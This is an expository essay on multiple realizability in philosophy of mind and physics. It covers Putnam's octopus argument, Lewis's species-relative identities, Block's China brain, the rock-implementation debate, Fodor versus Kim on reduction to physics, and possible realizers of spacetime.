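# Multiple realizability: from minds to the microstructure of spacetime

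## Functionalism, realization and reduction: the basic ideas

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different lower-level kinds can realize a single higher-level kind. Pain, the stock example, is multiply realizable if people, octopuses and some future robot can all be in pain while their internal states have little in common physically. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against the view that mental states are brain states. By the 1990s, as Polger (2024) recounts in *Multiple Realizability*, the standard view was that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience. Philosophers of physics have since asked whether temperature, the behaviour of fluids at their critical points and even spacetime are multiply realizable too, taking most of their vocabulary from the debate about minds.

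### Types, tokens and what a mental state is

David Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" We can correctly say that the note contains two words or four, because it has two word types, "remember" and "homework", and four word tokens, the separate inscriptions. Likewise, a headache on Monday and another on Tuesday are two tokens of one type of pain. A doctor who says that pain is common after surgery is talking about the type, since no single pain is common.

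The claim that mental states are physical states has two readings. On the token reading, each particular pain is some physical event. On the type reading, pain is the same kind of physical state wherever it occurs. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor noted in 1972 that the type claim entails the token claim but not the reverse. An octopus's unusual nervous system doesn't undermine the token claim, because the octopus's pain can still be a physical event. The debate over multiple realizability is almost entirely about the type claim.

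According to the identity theory, each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. The theory took its modern form in the 1950s, and its best-known statement is J.J.C. Smart's *Sensations and brain processes* (1959). Smart meant strict identity, in the sense that lightning is an electric discharge rather than a flash that accompanies one. He accepted that "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, just as "lightning" and "electric discharge" do; science had to discover that the latter two refer to the same thing. He rejected mere correlation because a sensation that was only correlated with a brain process would be something extra that physics left out. One can correlate footprints with a burglar, he wrote, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes the burglar.

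Functionalists instead define mental states by what they do. *What is Functionalism?* (Block 1996) uses the example of a carburettor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine, whatever it is made of. Pain, likewise, is whatever state does a certain job, of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an admittedly simplistic description. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, the belief that the body has been harmed, a desire for relief and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Including beliefs and desires in the description separates functionalists from the earlier behaviourists, who tried to define pain by stimulus and response alone.

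That job is the state's functional role, and whatever fills the role in a given creature is the realizer. In humans, the realizer of pain is perhaps the firing of C-fibres, nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever the neural basis of pain turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* illustrates the distinction with a circuit diagram, where a block is labelled "amplifier" and a valve or a transistor may do the amplifying. Philosophers disagree about whether the word "pain" names the role or the realizer. David Lewis and D.M. Armstrong took it to name the realizer, so their functional definitions led them to an identity theory. Most functionalists take it to name the role.

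### The parity machine

Block explains realization with a simple machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of signals. Suppose it is a closed box with a button and a pointer on the front. A signal is one press and release of the button. The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1 with the pointer at EVEN, since zero is even.

| | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
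|---|---|---|
| A press | pointer moves to ODD; machine goes to S2 | pointer moves to EVEN; machine goes to S1 |
| No press | pointer stays at EVEN; machine stays in S1 | pointer stays at ODD; machine stays in S2 |

One way to build it is with relays, switches that an electromagnet throws. A latching relay keeps its position after the current stops. Take two of them, A and B, with both arms to the left, and fix the pointer to A's arm. While the button is down, current runs through B's contacts and throws A to the side opposite B. While the button is up, current runs through A's contacts and throws B to the same side as A. So the first press sends A to the right and the pointer to ODD, and on release B follows. The second press sends A back to the left and the pointer to EVEN, and again B follows. In this box S1 is the condition of having both arms to the left, and S2 that of having both to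 the right. (Relay B earns its place. If A steered its own current, it would flap back and forth for as long as the finger stayed on the button.)

The water box uses no electricity. Its button works two valves. At rest, the first valve is open and a small chamber fills from a tank. Pressing the button closes the first valve and opens the second, which empties the chamber, so each press releases one dose however long it lasts. The dose falls on a seesaw with a cup on each side, one of which is always raised under the spout. The water fills the raised cup, its weight tips the seesaw, and the cup drains while the other cup sits under the spout. Some rain gauges count rainfall this way. The pointer is attached to the seesaw's axle. In this box, S1 is the seesaw leaning left and S2 is the seesaw leaning right.

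The two boxes share no material and store their state in different numbers of parts. On Block's account, both can still be in S1 because S1 is entirely relational. To be in S1 is to have some property P for which there is another property Q, such that a press while the box has P moves the pointer to ODD and gives the box Q, and a press while it has Q moves the pointer to EVEN and gives it back P. Philosophers call S1 a second-order property, the property of having some property that meets a condition. The property that plays the role of P in a given box is the realizer of S1 in that box.

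The table fixes how many states there are, which follows which, and what the pointer does, including what would happen on a press that nobody makes. It leaves open the material, size, speed and number of parts, as well as the route between states. While a finger holds the button down, for example, the relay box has one arm left and one right, an arrangement that matches no state in the table. Block points out that the table even allows the mechanism to be an immaterial soul, provided it follows the rules. The physical state alone does not determine the functional state either. The same relay, with its arm in the same position, might mean "door locked" in a burglar alarm and nothing when it sits unconnected on a workbench. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes this using Sydney Shoemaker's distinction between core and total realizers. The core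 realizer is the state that corresponds to S1, here the position of the arms. The total realizer is that state together with the others whose relations to it complete the pattern.

The table must also hold for presses that nobody makes, because otherwise anything would realize anything. Block imagines somebody shouting "one" at a bucket of water twice. We can pair the bucket's condition at the first shout with S1 and the heat it gave off with "Odd", then its condition at the second shout with S2 and the heat with "Even". Under this pairing, what the bucket actually did matches the table. But nothing in the bucket guarantees that it would have behaved as the table requires if nobody had shouted, whereas the wiring and the seesaw do guarantee this in the boxes. So the water box is a parity machine and the bucket is not, though both are mostly water.

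### Three claims that are easy to run together

Polger counts a kind as multiply realizable if it "actually or possibly" has more than one realizer. This definition is wide enough to cover at least three claims.

One claim is that different species realize the same state differently. Polger's example is memory, which humans have by way of the hippocampus and bees by way of structures called mushroom bodies. Supporting this claim requires both anatomical evidence and a reason to think that humans and bees have the same kind of memory. In the box example, the parallel is a relay box and a water box on the same shelf.

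A more radical claim is that a single individual realizes the same state differently at different times. A parity box that kept counting after its owner replaced its relays with valves would be an example. Evidence that brains do this has to come from following one brain over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the claim to Block in the late 1970s and to Ronald Endicott, who in 1993 pointed out that brains reassign functions after injury, during development or when tasks change. Terence Horgan went further and suggested that the variation might occur within one person at a single moment, though he stressed that nobody knew.

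Another claim is that some possible being could realize the state differently, such as a Martian with green slime for a nervous system or a box of cogs that nobody has built. The argument doesn't require finding such a being. It assumes that we can conceive of one and that whatever we can conceive is possible. The second assumption is shaky, because people could once conceive of a solid uranium sphere weighing more than a tonne, which physics rules out, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

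The importance of the claim about possible beings depends on how one understands identity. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, then nothing could have one without the other. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of a creature with pain and no C-fibres would refute the claim that pain is C-fibre firing. But Smart thought his identities were contingent, like that of lightning with electric discharge, and a defender of that view can ask why a fictional Martian should count against a claim about this world. Philosophers who came to regard identities as necessary have tended to argue about possible cases, while those closer to the brain sciences have tended to argue about actual ones.

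Functionalism is compatible with all three claims but entails none of them. A functional definition describes a job without specifying how many kinds of thing can do it. If every parity machine ever built had used relays, the table would still be true and S1 would have only one realizer. The job might even be so demanding that only one kind of mechanism could do it. Putnam conceded that parallel evolution across the universe might always lead to the same physical correlate of pain, though he thought it very unlikely. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007) allows that each type of organism that feels pain may have a single type of physical state that realizes it. How many realizers pain has is a question for biologists. The inference also fails in the other direction, since someone could accept that pain goes with many kinds of physical state but deny that a functional role unites them.

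### Reduction and bridge laws

Multiple realizability became a topic in the philosophy of science because it seems to pose a problem for reduction. On Ernest Nagel's 1961 account, one reduces a higher-level theory by deriving its laws from those of a lower-level theory. The two theories often have different vocabularies. Thermodynamics has the word "heat" and the mechanics of molecules does not, so the derivation needs a further premise that links the terms, called a bridge law, such as "heat is mean molecular kinetic energy". If the lower-level theory has the law that every B1 is a B2, and the bridge laws are that A1 is B1 and that A2 is B2, then the higher-level law that every A1 is an A2 follows by substitution.

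Philosophers disagree about what sort of statement a bridge law is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel thought it might express a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact. Many philosophers have wanted the fact to be an identity, because a reliable correlation does not seem to be enough for reduction. In metals, thermal and electrical conductivity are correlated so regularly that physicists can deduce laws about one from laws about the other, but nobody concludes that electrical conduction reduces to heat conduction; both reduce to the microscopic theory of matter.

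The derivation is also seldom exact. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration, while Newton's theory makes the acceleration depend on the distance to the earth's centre, so only a close approximation to Galileo's law follows from Newton's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* describes how Nagel came to allow such approximations in his model.

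Suppose that pain is C-fibre firing in people and something quite different in octopuses. Then no single lower-level term exists for a bridge law to link to "pain", and a general law about pain cannot be derived from any single law about nerves. Philosophers disagree about whether this blocks reduction, and philosophers of physics have had the same argument over temperature.

### Spacetime, in as much detail as the argument needs

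In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, spacetime is a four-dimensional manifold of events, each of them a place at a moment. Roughly, a manifold is smooth and continuous, so four numbers are enough to label the events around any given one. The manifold has a metric, a set of numbers at each point that gives the distance to nearby points, and it is Lorentzian when the metric distinguishes time from space. In a small region, the metric gives the square of the distance in space between two events minus the square of the distance light travels in the time between them. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the result is negative for two events one second and 100,000 kilometres apart, and a fast enough traveller could be present at both. If the events are 400,000 kilometres apart instead, the result is positive and nothing can get from one to the other.

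The Einstein field equations relate the curvature of this spacetime to the matter and energy in it:

G_ab + Λ g_ab = (8πG/c⁴) T_ab

The Einstein tensor, G_ab, describes an aspect of the curvature and depends on how the metric, g_ab, varies from point to point. Λ is the cosmological constant, a fixed number that gives even empty space some curvature. On the right, T_ab is the stress-energy tensor, which describes the density and flow of the energy and momentum of matter; G, without labels, is Newton's gravitational constant, and c is the speed of light. The labels a and b each run over the four dimensions, so the one line stands for a set of equations. These equations don't determine whether the metric is a basic ingredient of the world or a large-scale summary of something else, much as the parity table doesn't determine what is in the box.

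Most physicists expect there to be something else, or at least something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Gravity* locates the conflict in the two sides of general relativity's equations. General relativity assigns every quantity a definite value at every point, but the best theories of matter are quantum theories, in which quantities such as the strength of an electric field generally have only probabilities for a range of values. Physicists have tried treating gravity as a quantum field, as they did with electromagnetism, but the usual method of calculation then produces infinities that they cannot remove. There is also a conceptual difficulty, because ordinary quantum theory needs a fixed spacetime in which fields can fluctuate, and here spacetime itself would fluctuate.

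A theory of quantum gravity would underlie both general relativity and quantum theory. It should matter at a length of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, obtained by combining c, G and Planck's constant, the basic constant of quantum theory. This length is so small that direct tests are close to impossible. At that scale, spacetime may have a microstructure that is not a smooth manifold. String theorists posit tiny vibrating strings, while in loop quantum gravity physicists apply quantum theory to the geometry of space. Whatever the microstructure, the theory must recover the Einstein field equations of general relativity as its approximate dynamics in some limit, just as Galileo's law can be recovered from Newton's. Those equations predicted the bending of light and gravitational waves, and observers have found both.

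Several candidate realizers of spacetime, with quite different microstructures, might pass that test. An anatomist can compare two actual realizers of memory, the human hippocampus and the mushroom bodies of a bee. But we have only one spacetime to study and no settled view of what, if anything, realizes it, so for now the rival microstructures are hypothetical, like the box of cogs that nobody has built.

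## Pain in mammals and octopuses: Putnam's argument

Putnam published his argument against the identity theory in 1967 as *Psychological Predicates*, which is better known by its reprint title, *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975). Like Smart, he accepted that "pain" and "brain state" could refer to the same thing despite differing in meaning. He therefore treated "pain is a brain state" as an empirical hypothesis and argued that a rival hypothesis is more plausible.

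### Pain as a functional state

In the rival hypothesis, an organism is a probabilistic automaton. Such a system has a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of a state and a complete set of sensory inputs. The parity table is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. A table for an imaginary sea creature with a single feeler might look like this:

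| | Creature in S1 | Creature in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinch | 90%: pulls the feeler in, goes to S2; 10%: does not move, stays in S1 | keeps the feeler in, stays in S2 |
| No pinch | keeps feeding, stays in S1 | 70%: keeps the feeler in, stays in S2; 30%: puts the feeler out, goes to S1 |

As with the parity machine, the table identifies S1 and S2 only by their place in this pattern. But Putnam assumes a physical specification of the sense organs and the organs of movement, so the table's inputs and outputs have a fixed connection to a body.

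Many tables can correctly describe the same animal. A biologist who also tracked the creature's hunger, for example, would need a table with more than two states. Putnam defines a Description of a system as any true statement that the system has distinct states related to each other, and to its inputs and outputs, by the probabilities in a given table. The creature's state and functional organization are always relative to a particular Description.

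His hypothesis about pain then has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, which amounts to having the right kind of functional organization.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. Each Description of that kind goes with certain sensory inputs, and an organism that fits the Description feels pain exactly when it is receiving at least one of them.

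Functionalists often say that pain is one of the states in the table, like S1. Putnam's version differs slightly, because its last clause makes pain the condition of receiving certain inputs while having the right organization. He included the clause about parts to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain.

Putnam explains only roughly what he means by "of a certain kind". The organism must have something like an ordering of preferences and be able to learn from experience. It must also have sensors that normally signal damage or dangerous heat or pressure, and it must rank the inputs from those sensors as very undesirable. The imaginary sea creature has such a sensor but meets none of the other conditions.

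An organism that ranks a condition as very undesirable won't always avoid it, since it may put up with the condition to get something it values more. This supports Putnam's case against behaviourism. In *The Nature of Mental States*, he objects that behaviourists can't specify the relevant behaviour except as "behaving as if in pain". He also imagines two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut, one of which has lost its pain fibres too. Neither can move, so they behave the same way, but only one can feel pain.

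### The argument against the identity theory

Putnam's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If pain is a brain state, there is one physical-chemical state that every organism in pain is in, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, and there may be creatures elsewhere in the universe that do.
3. It is unlikely that the brains of all these creatures share such a state.
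4. Identity theorists hold that every psychological state is a brain state. Their theory is therefore false if even one psychological predicate, such as "hungry", clearly applies to both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical-chemical correlate in each.
5. It is overwhelmingly probable that some predicate does this.
6. So the identity theory is very probably false.

The requirement in the first premise is hard to meet. Even if a neuroscientist found one state in every animal on earth that feels pain, the laws of nature would also have to guarantee the same state in any extraterrestrial that feels pain. The point about hunger makes the identity theorist's task harder, because the theory must now hold for every psychological state and a single failure is enough for Putnam's argument.

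Putnam does not prove his case. He supports his concession about parallel evolution by noting that octopuses and mammals evolved similar eyes. He also sees that an identity theorist could define "state A or state B" as a single physical-chemical state, but dismisses this as ad hoc in half a sentence. He offers no anatomical evidence that hunger differs in the two animals, and he asserts without argument that octopuses feel pain.

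Philosophers have since restated the argument in deductive form. *Multiple realizability and functionalism* (Speaks, 2018) gives a version in which distinct creatures share a mental property but no interesting physical-chemical properties, so the mental property is not a physical-chemical one. The qualifier "interesting" is needed because any two animals share some physical properties, such as containing carbon. Speaks also gives a version that requires only that such creatures be possible, but an identity theorist who takes pain to be C-fibre firing has little reason to grant even that.

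Putnam supports his own hypothesis by pointing to how people recognize mental states. We judge from their behaviour whether animals are hungry or in pain, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organization than of similar physical detail. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if its behaviour never seemed directed towards drinking and drinking never satisfied it. So any animal that counts as thirsty will at least appear to have roughly the right organization. Putnam also thinks psychologists are more likely than neurophysiologists to find laws that hold across species.

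The argument from behaviour is weaker than it looks. If we call the octopus hungry because it behaves as hungry mammals do, we should expect hungry animals to be functionally alike. Putnam himself describes the similarity as an artefact of how we identify these states. It remains open whether "hungry" refers to one kind of state in both animals or a different state in each.

### Lewis: one brain state for us, another for octopuses

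David Lewis thought that "pain" could pick out a different brain state in octopuses than in mammals. He argued this in a 1969 review of the book that contained Putnam's paper, using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The claims that there is only one winning lottery number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 look inconsistent, but they can all be true if there is one winning number per week, and 03 won this week and 61 last week. In the same way, there may be one brain state that is pain for each type of nervous system, with C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs. Octopuses would then refute only the claim that pain is the same brain state in all animals, which an identity theorist doesn't need to hold.

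The reply follows from Lewis's account of what mental words mean. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compares them to the letters in a detective's story. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body and then recounts what each of them did. The listeners have never met these names before, but the story tells them enough to work out that X is whoever did the things it ascribes to X. If Plum did them, X is Plum. Common knowledge about the mind is a story of this kind, with pain as one of its characters:

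- Pain is the state that occupies a certain causal role, by the meaning of "pain".
- A certain neural state occupies that role, as physiologists will one day discover.
- Therefore pain is that neural state.

If a different state occupies the role in octopuses, the argument identifies octopus pain with that state. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) restricts such identities to kinds of creature, so that pain-in-humans is one physical state and pain-in-Martians may be another. These are still identities between types, since many people share pain-in-humans on many occasions, so we need not fall back on the token claim.

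Lewis also warns against finding variation too easily. Suppose two calculators have the same design, and in each a switch determines which of two registers stores the number being carried. If the switches are set differently, one could say that a state of register A does the job in one machine and a state of register B in the other. One could equally say that in both machines a state of whichever register the switch selects does the job, and then there is no variation. If some people do a kind of thinking on the left side of the brain and others on the right, he suggests, that may be a similar case.

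A functionalist can reply that Lewis still needs to explain what humans and octopuses in pain have in common. They presumably share something, which is why one word applies to both, but listing a brain state for each species doesn't identify it. Functionalists say the shared feature is having some state that plays the pain role.

Lewis accepts that this common property exists but argues that it can't be pain, because pain causes things and this property doesn't. The neural state makes a person wince, and adding the property of having some state or other that plays the role would count the cause twice. He compares this to saying that some meat cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when somebody fried it in Footscray. On this view, the two sides agree about which properties there are and disagree about which of them "pain" names. The dispute matters to anyone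 who wants a science of pain in general, even though it looks verbal, because on Lewis's account such a science would have no single cause to study.

The restriction to a species has its own problems. Lewis wanted to allow for a madman, a human in whom the state that is pain in other people plays a quite different role. *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) therefore makes whether someone is in pain depend on the role that their state plays in an appropriate population. Its four criteria are that the population should be us, should include the individual, should not be one in which the individual is exceptional, and should be a natural kind, such as a species. These criteria may conflict. The madman is exceptional among humans, but he counts as being in pain because he is human.

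Eric Schwitzgebel, in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), points out that all four of Lewis's criteria for choosing the relevant population concern the individual's relations to others. Suppose a man is in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. Lewis's theory implies that he is in pain. If somebody then killed all the normal people, the state would play the role of hunger among the survivors. His pain would therefore become hunger without any change inside him, and few people think that pain works like that.

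In the closing paragraphs of the paper, which Lewis (1983) reprinted with a postscript, Lewis insists that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pain already covers how they feel. Ned Block doubted that functionalists were entitled to this claim.

### Block: a billion people running one mind

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block describes two ways a theory of mind can go wrong. A chauvinist theory denies minds to things that have them, as Putnam argues the identity theory does to octopuses. A liberal theory attributes minds to things that lack them, and Block argues that functionalism does this.

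Block starts with a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functional definition replaces the mental words with "some state". To be in pain is to be in a state that is caused by skin damage and that causes both a cry of "ouch" and another state, which wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of "ouch" that fits this definition and feels nothing. Functionalists reply that the real theory is far richer, so Block's main example is a system that matches a human being in every square of an adequate machine table.

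Block imagines that the government of China agrees to realize a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and a simple job corresponding to one square of the table. One citizen might wait until satellites overhead display the letter G and a particular signal arrives from the sense organs of an artificial body, then send another signal to the body's muscles and change the display to M. Together, the citizens give the body the same functional organization as a specific human, so on the simplest version of functionalism the whole system should be in pain when somebody burns the body's hand. Block thinks there is at least an initial reason to doubt that the system feels anything.

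He answers several objections. The system would be very slow, but so might a race of intelligent aliens whom we could understand only through time-lapse films. A brain seems no more suited to having feelings than a crowd does, but we know from our own case that brains can have them. The body would scream, but the best explanation is that people designed the system to imitate us.

Putnam's clause about parts seems to exclude the system, since each citizen can feel pain. Block argues that no version of the clause works. If it excludes only things whose parts all have the right organization, it doesn't exclude the Chinese system, because the system's artificial body has no feelings. If it excludes anything with even one such part, it implies that pregnant women can't feel pain. So Block tries excluding things whose sentient parts are crucial to their organization, and he tests this version with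 a thought experiment. Tiny people in another part of the universe fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles, and they use them to make imitation carbon and oxygen. A human colonist who eats and breathes this matter for some years ends up made mostly of spaceships. Their crews are crucial to how the colonist's body works, but the colonist's brain cells work as before, and Block sees no reason to think that the colonist would stop feeling pain.

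How much this damages Putnam is less clear. Block admits that intuitions are fallible, and his argument relies on the principle that one should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence when there is no independent reason to believe either. Putnam has offered an independent reason, whether or not it is a good one. Block also directs the argument mainly at functionalists like Lewis, who define mental states by common knowledge, and to a lesser degree at those like Putnam, who leave the definition to scientific psychology. The crowd need not process information the way psychologists find that humans do. But a functionalist who excludes the crowd for that reason may also exclude octopuses, or Martians with a different psychology, and Block concludes that no version of functionalism can avoid both liberalism and chauvinism.

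### Everything is an automaton under some Description

Putnam remarks in passing that his clause requiring organisms to be probabilistic automata is empty, because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. This did not weaken his argument in 1967, because the next clause excludes things like stones, which have no Description that includes preferences or learning.

Twenty years later he had changed his mind. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings affect, realizes every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton without inputs runs for seven minutes, starting in state A and switching between A and B every minute. A stone sitting in the sun is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its conditions in the seven minutes r1 to r7. If we define A as "r1 or r3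 or r5 or r7" and B as "r2 or r4 or r6", the stone goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton, and the laws of physics together with its surroundings ensure that each condition leads to the next. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

Requiring the right inputs and outputs limits the trick, because it excludes things like stones. But one can still use the trick to assign any internal states one likes to a system that has the right inputs and outputs. Putnam concluded that functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, which he had rejected because of the animals with cut nerves.

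The standard reply is that a machine table also covers states and inputs that never occur, which is why Block's bucket failed as a parity machine. Block uses the same point to explain how the Chinese system could match a person's organization for only an hour. Putnam's labels cover only the conditions that the stone actually passed through. If the stone had been warmer in the third minute, its condition would have had no label, and nothing would guarantee that B came next. Putnam also defines A and B by joining conditions with "or", which is odd because he had refused to let the identity theorist do the same with brain states.

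David Chalmers showed in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that satisfying the right counterfactuals is not enough to implement an automaton. A rock containing a clock and a dial would satisfy them for any automaton without inputs. The clock ensures that the rock never repeats a state, whatever happens to it, and the dial's settings correspond to the automaton's possible starting states. Chalmers therefore added a requirement about causal structure, that the state of the whole system must consist of the states of many parts, and each part's next state must depend on the present states of the others as the formal description specifies. A brain or a computer may meet this condition, but the rock does not.

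*Representation and Reality* also contains an objection that the reply does not address. Putnam turns the octopus argument against functionalism there, arguing that creatures can share a mental state without sharing a computational state, just as they can without sharing a brain state. His 1967 paper had already left room for this objection. He wrote that the difficult step would be to get from models of particular organisms to a form of description that fits different species, and that his clauses would not be precise until somebody had done this. His theory needed one functional organization common to all creatures in pain, just as he had required identity theorists to find one physical state common to them all.

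According to a review of *Representation and Reality*, Putnam later gave up on a general reduction of mental states to computational states, though he still allowed that each particular mental state may depend on a computational state. In *A Science of Tuesdays*, in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor quotes him as later calling the idea of an ideal psychological theory "utopian". Putnam had used the same word in 1967 for the work of developing and verifying his own hypothesis, and had added that the brain-state theorist's task was no less utopian.

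## Money and jade: Fodor's argument against reduction and Kim's reply

Putnam used octopuses to argue against one theory of the mind. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) used the same sort of variety to argue against the claim that every other science will eventually reduce to physics. These other sciences, such as economics, psychology and geology, are called the special sciences. Many philosophers accepted the claim, and some required any theory in psychology to be reducible. Their view oddly implies that a special science ought to disappear as it succeeds.

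Fodor thought these philosophers had confused two claims. Token physicalism is the claim that every event studied in any science is a physical event. Reductionism adds that every kind in a special science corresponds to a kind in physics. Fodor accepted token physicalism but rejected reductionism.

### Why money is not a physical kind

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law: when two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic values, people hoard the more valuable kind and the less valuable kind drives it out of circulation (Loewer 2009, *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*). The law supposedly explains why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s, when large quantities of paper money entered the economy. Fodor doesn't need the law to be true, since any true generalization in economics would serve his purpose.

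Every payment is a physical event, so physics applies to it. But some people pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all of these would be a long list with "or" between the items. The items might turn out to form a single physical kind, but Fodor says this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". Even that wouldn't be enough for a reduction, which needs a bridge law, because a law must also cover payments that nobody has made, in kinds of money that nobody has invented.

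Fodor uses "natural kind" to mean, roughly, whatever a science's laws are about. Many objects have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such objects, so they don't form a natural kind. Fodor admits that this explains one unclear notion by another, since people who disagree about which things are kinds will probably disagree about which generalizations are laws.

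### The schema with a long "or"

Suppose a special science has a law that S1 situations bring about S2 situations. For Gresham's law, S1 would be the arrival of bad money and S2 the hoarding of good money. The table compares the reduction Fodor attacks with what he thinks we should expect instead. P and Q stand for physical kinds.

| | One realizer each | Many unlike realizers |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the special science | S1 → S2 | S1 → S2 |
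| Bridge statements | S1 ↔ P; S2 ↔ Q | S1 ↔ (P1 or P2 or … or Pn); S2 ↔ (Q1 or Q2 or … or Qn) |
| Laws of physics | P → Q | P1 → Q1; P2 → Q2; … ; Pn → Qn |

A reductionist can point out that the right-hand column still permits a derivation. If each P leads to its own Q, then anything that is P1 or P2 or any other listed P leads to one of the listed Qs. Replacing the two lists with S1 and S2 gives the law of the special science.

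Fodor accepts that the long conditional is true whenever the special science's law has no exceptions, but he denies that it is a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But he doesn't think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Joining two laws with "or" produces a truth that isn't a law. The bridge statements contain the same lists, so they aren't laws either, and reduction in the classical sense fails even though physics covers every payment.

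Fodor's sunlight example relies more on intuition than on argument. He concedes that one could call the combined statement a law, but says we could then no longer define a science's kinds as whatever its laws are about, and he has no other definition.

He also claims that his version has the advantage of allowing exceptions. The laws of economics and psychology have exceptions, and Fodor assumes that those of basic physics do not. If exceptionless bridge laws connected the two, as in the middle column, the laws of economics could have no exceptions either. In the right-hand column, S1 might have a realizer that physics doesn't connect with any of the Qs. When that realizer occurs, S1 happens without S2, and no law of physics is broken. Economists could remove such exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no generalizations left to make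 about money.

Fodor argues that even if brains were outside our skulls, neurologists would still lack the categories that psychologists need, because quite different neural structures may serve the same psychological function. On this view, the special sciences don't exist just because particles are too small to see or brains are hidden.

### Jade

Jaegwon Kim thought Fodor had not followed his own premises far enough. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) grants that pain has many dissimilar realizers and asks why a list of dissimilar kinds should be unsuitable for laws. Fodor calls the list "wildly disjunctive", but that label does not explain why.

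Kim argues from the example of jade. People once thought jade was a single mineral, but the word covers two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. "Jade is green" would seem to be a very well confirmed law. Now suppose we learn from the records that every piece was jadeite. We still have just as much evidence that jadeite is green, but we have none about nephrite, so we should no longer consider "jade is green" well confirmed.

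Philosophers call a generalization projectible if observing some instances of it gives us reason to expect the same of the next one. Many take projectibility to be a mark of a law. "Jade is green" isn't projectible because "jade" refers to two unlike minerals. If we allowed any two kinds to be joined in this way, it would be far too easy to confirm generalizations. For example, a thousand black ravens are all instances of "everything that is a raven or a swan is black", so they would confirm that statement and give us evidence that swans are black.

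One might object that any kind can be split up with an "or", since every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim replies that an "or" causes trouble only when the things it joins are unlike in the relevant way, and emeralds from different continents are alike in that way.

Kim then applies the point to pain. Suppose pain has one neural realizer in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Functionalists say that being in pain is having some property that plays the pain role. If these three are the only properties that play it, Kim argues, then being in pain is just having the first, the second or the third. The functionalist therefore can't dismiss this disjunctive property as unfit for laws while treating pain as a respectable scientific kind. Evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious would give us no reason to expect the same of Martians, since the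 law holds for humans because of how their brains are wired.

The example is less convincing than it looks because it relies on anxiety. On the standard functional description, causing anxiety is part of what makes a state pain, so a Martian state that never caused anxiety would be a poor candidate for pain. Kim concedes in a footnote that his argument is hard to state against functionalists who define pain through a complete psychological theory, since humans and Martians could then share pain only if the same theory held for both. His argument works better for generalizations that go beyond the definition, such as how quickly pain fades or which drugs relieve it.

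He also gives a more direct argument:

1. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about.
2. A particular pain has exactly the causal powers of its physical realizer on that occasion.
3. The realizers of pain have different causal powers, which is what it means to call them unlike.
4. So pains don't form a scientific kind.

Kim calls the second step the causal inheritance principle. Denying it would mean that pains have causal powers that nothing physical accounts for, which few physicalists would accept. The third step is easier to resist. A coin and a cheque differ in most of their causal powers (only the cheque burns, for example), but both can pay a debt. Fodor had already made a similar point in 1974, when he noted that any two things, however physically different, share indefinitely many properties, and asked why some of these shouldn't support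 the laws of a special science. Kim needs the realizers to differ in the powers that matter to psychology, and physical differences alone don't establish that.

### Separate reductions, or no such kind as pain

Kim proposes replacing the single bridge law with several restricted ones. A restricted bridge law for humans would state that, if something is human, it is in pain exactly when it has a certain neural property. With enough such laws, one could derive human psychology from human neurobiology, and likewise derive the psychology of reptiles and Martians from the workings of their own bodies. Kim calls these local reductions and thinks they are the norm outside psychology too. The idea extends Lewis's suggestion that pain is a different state in different kinds of creature.

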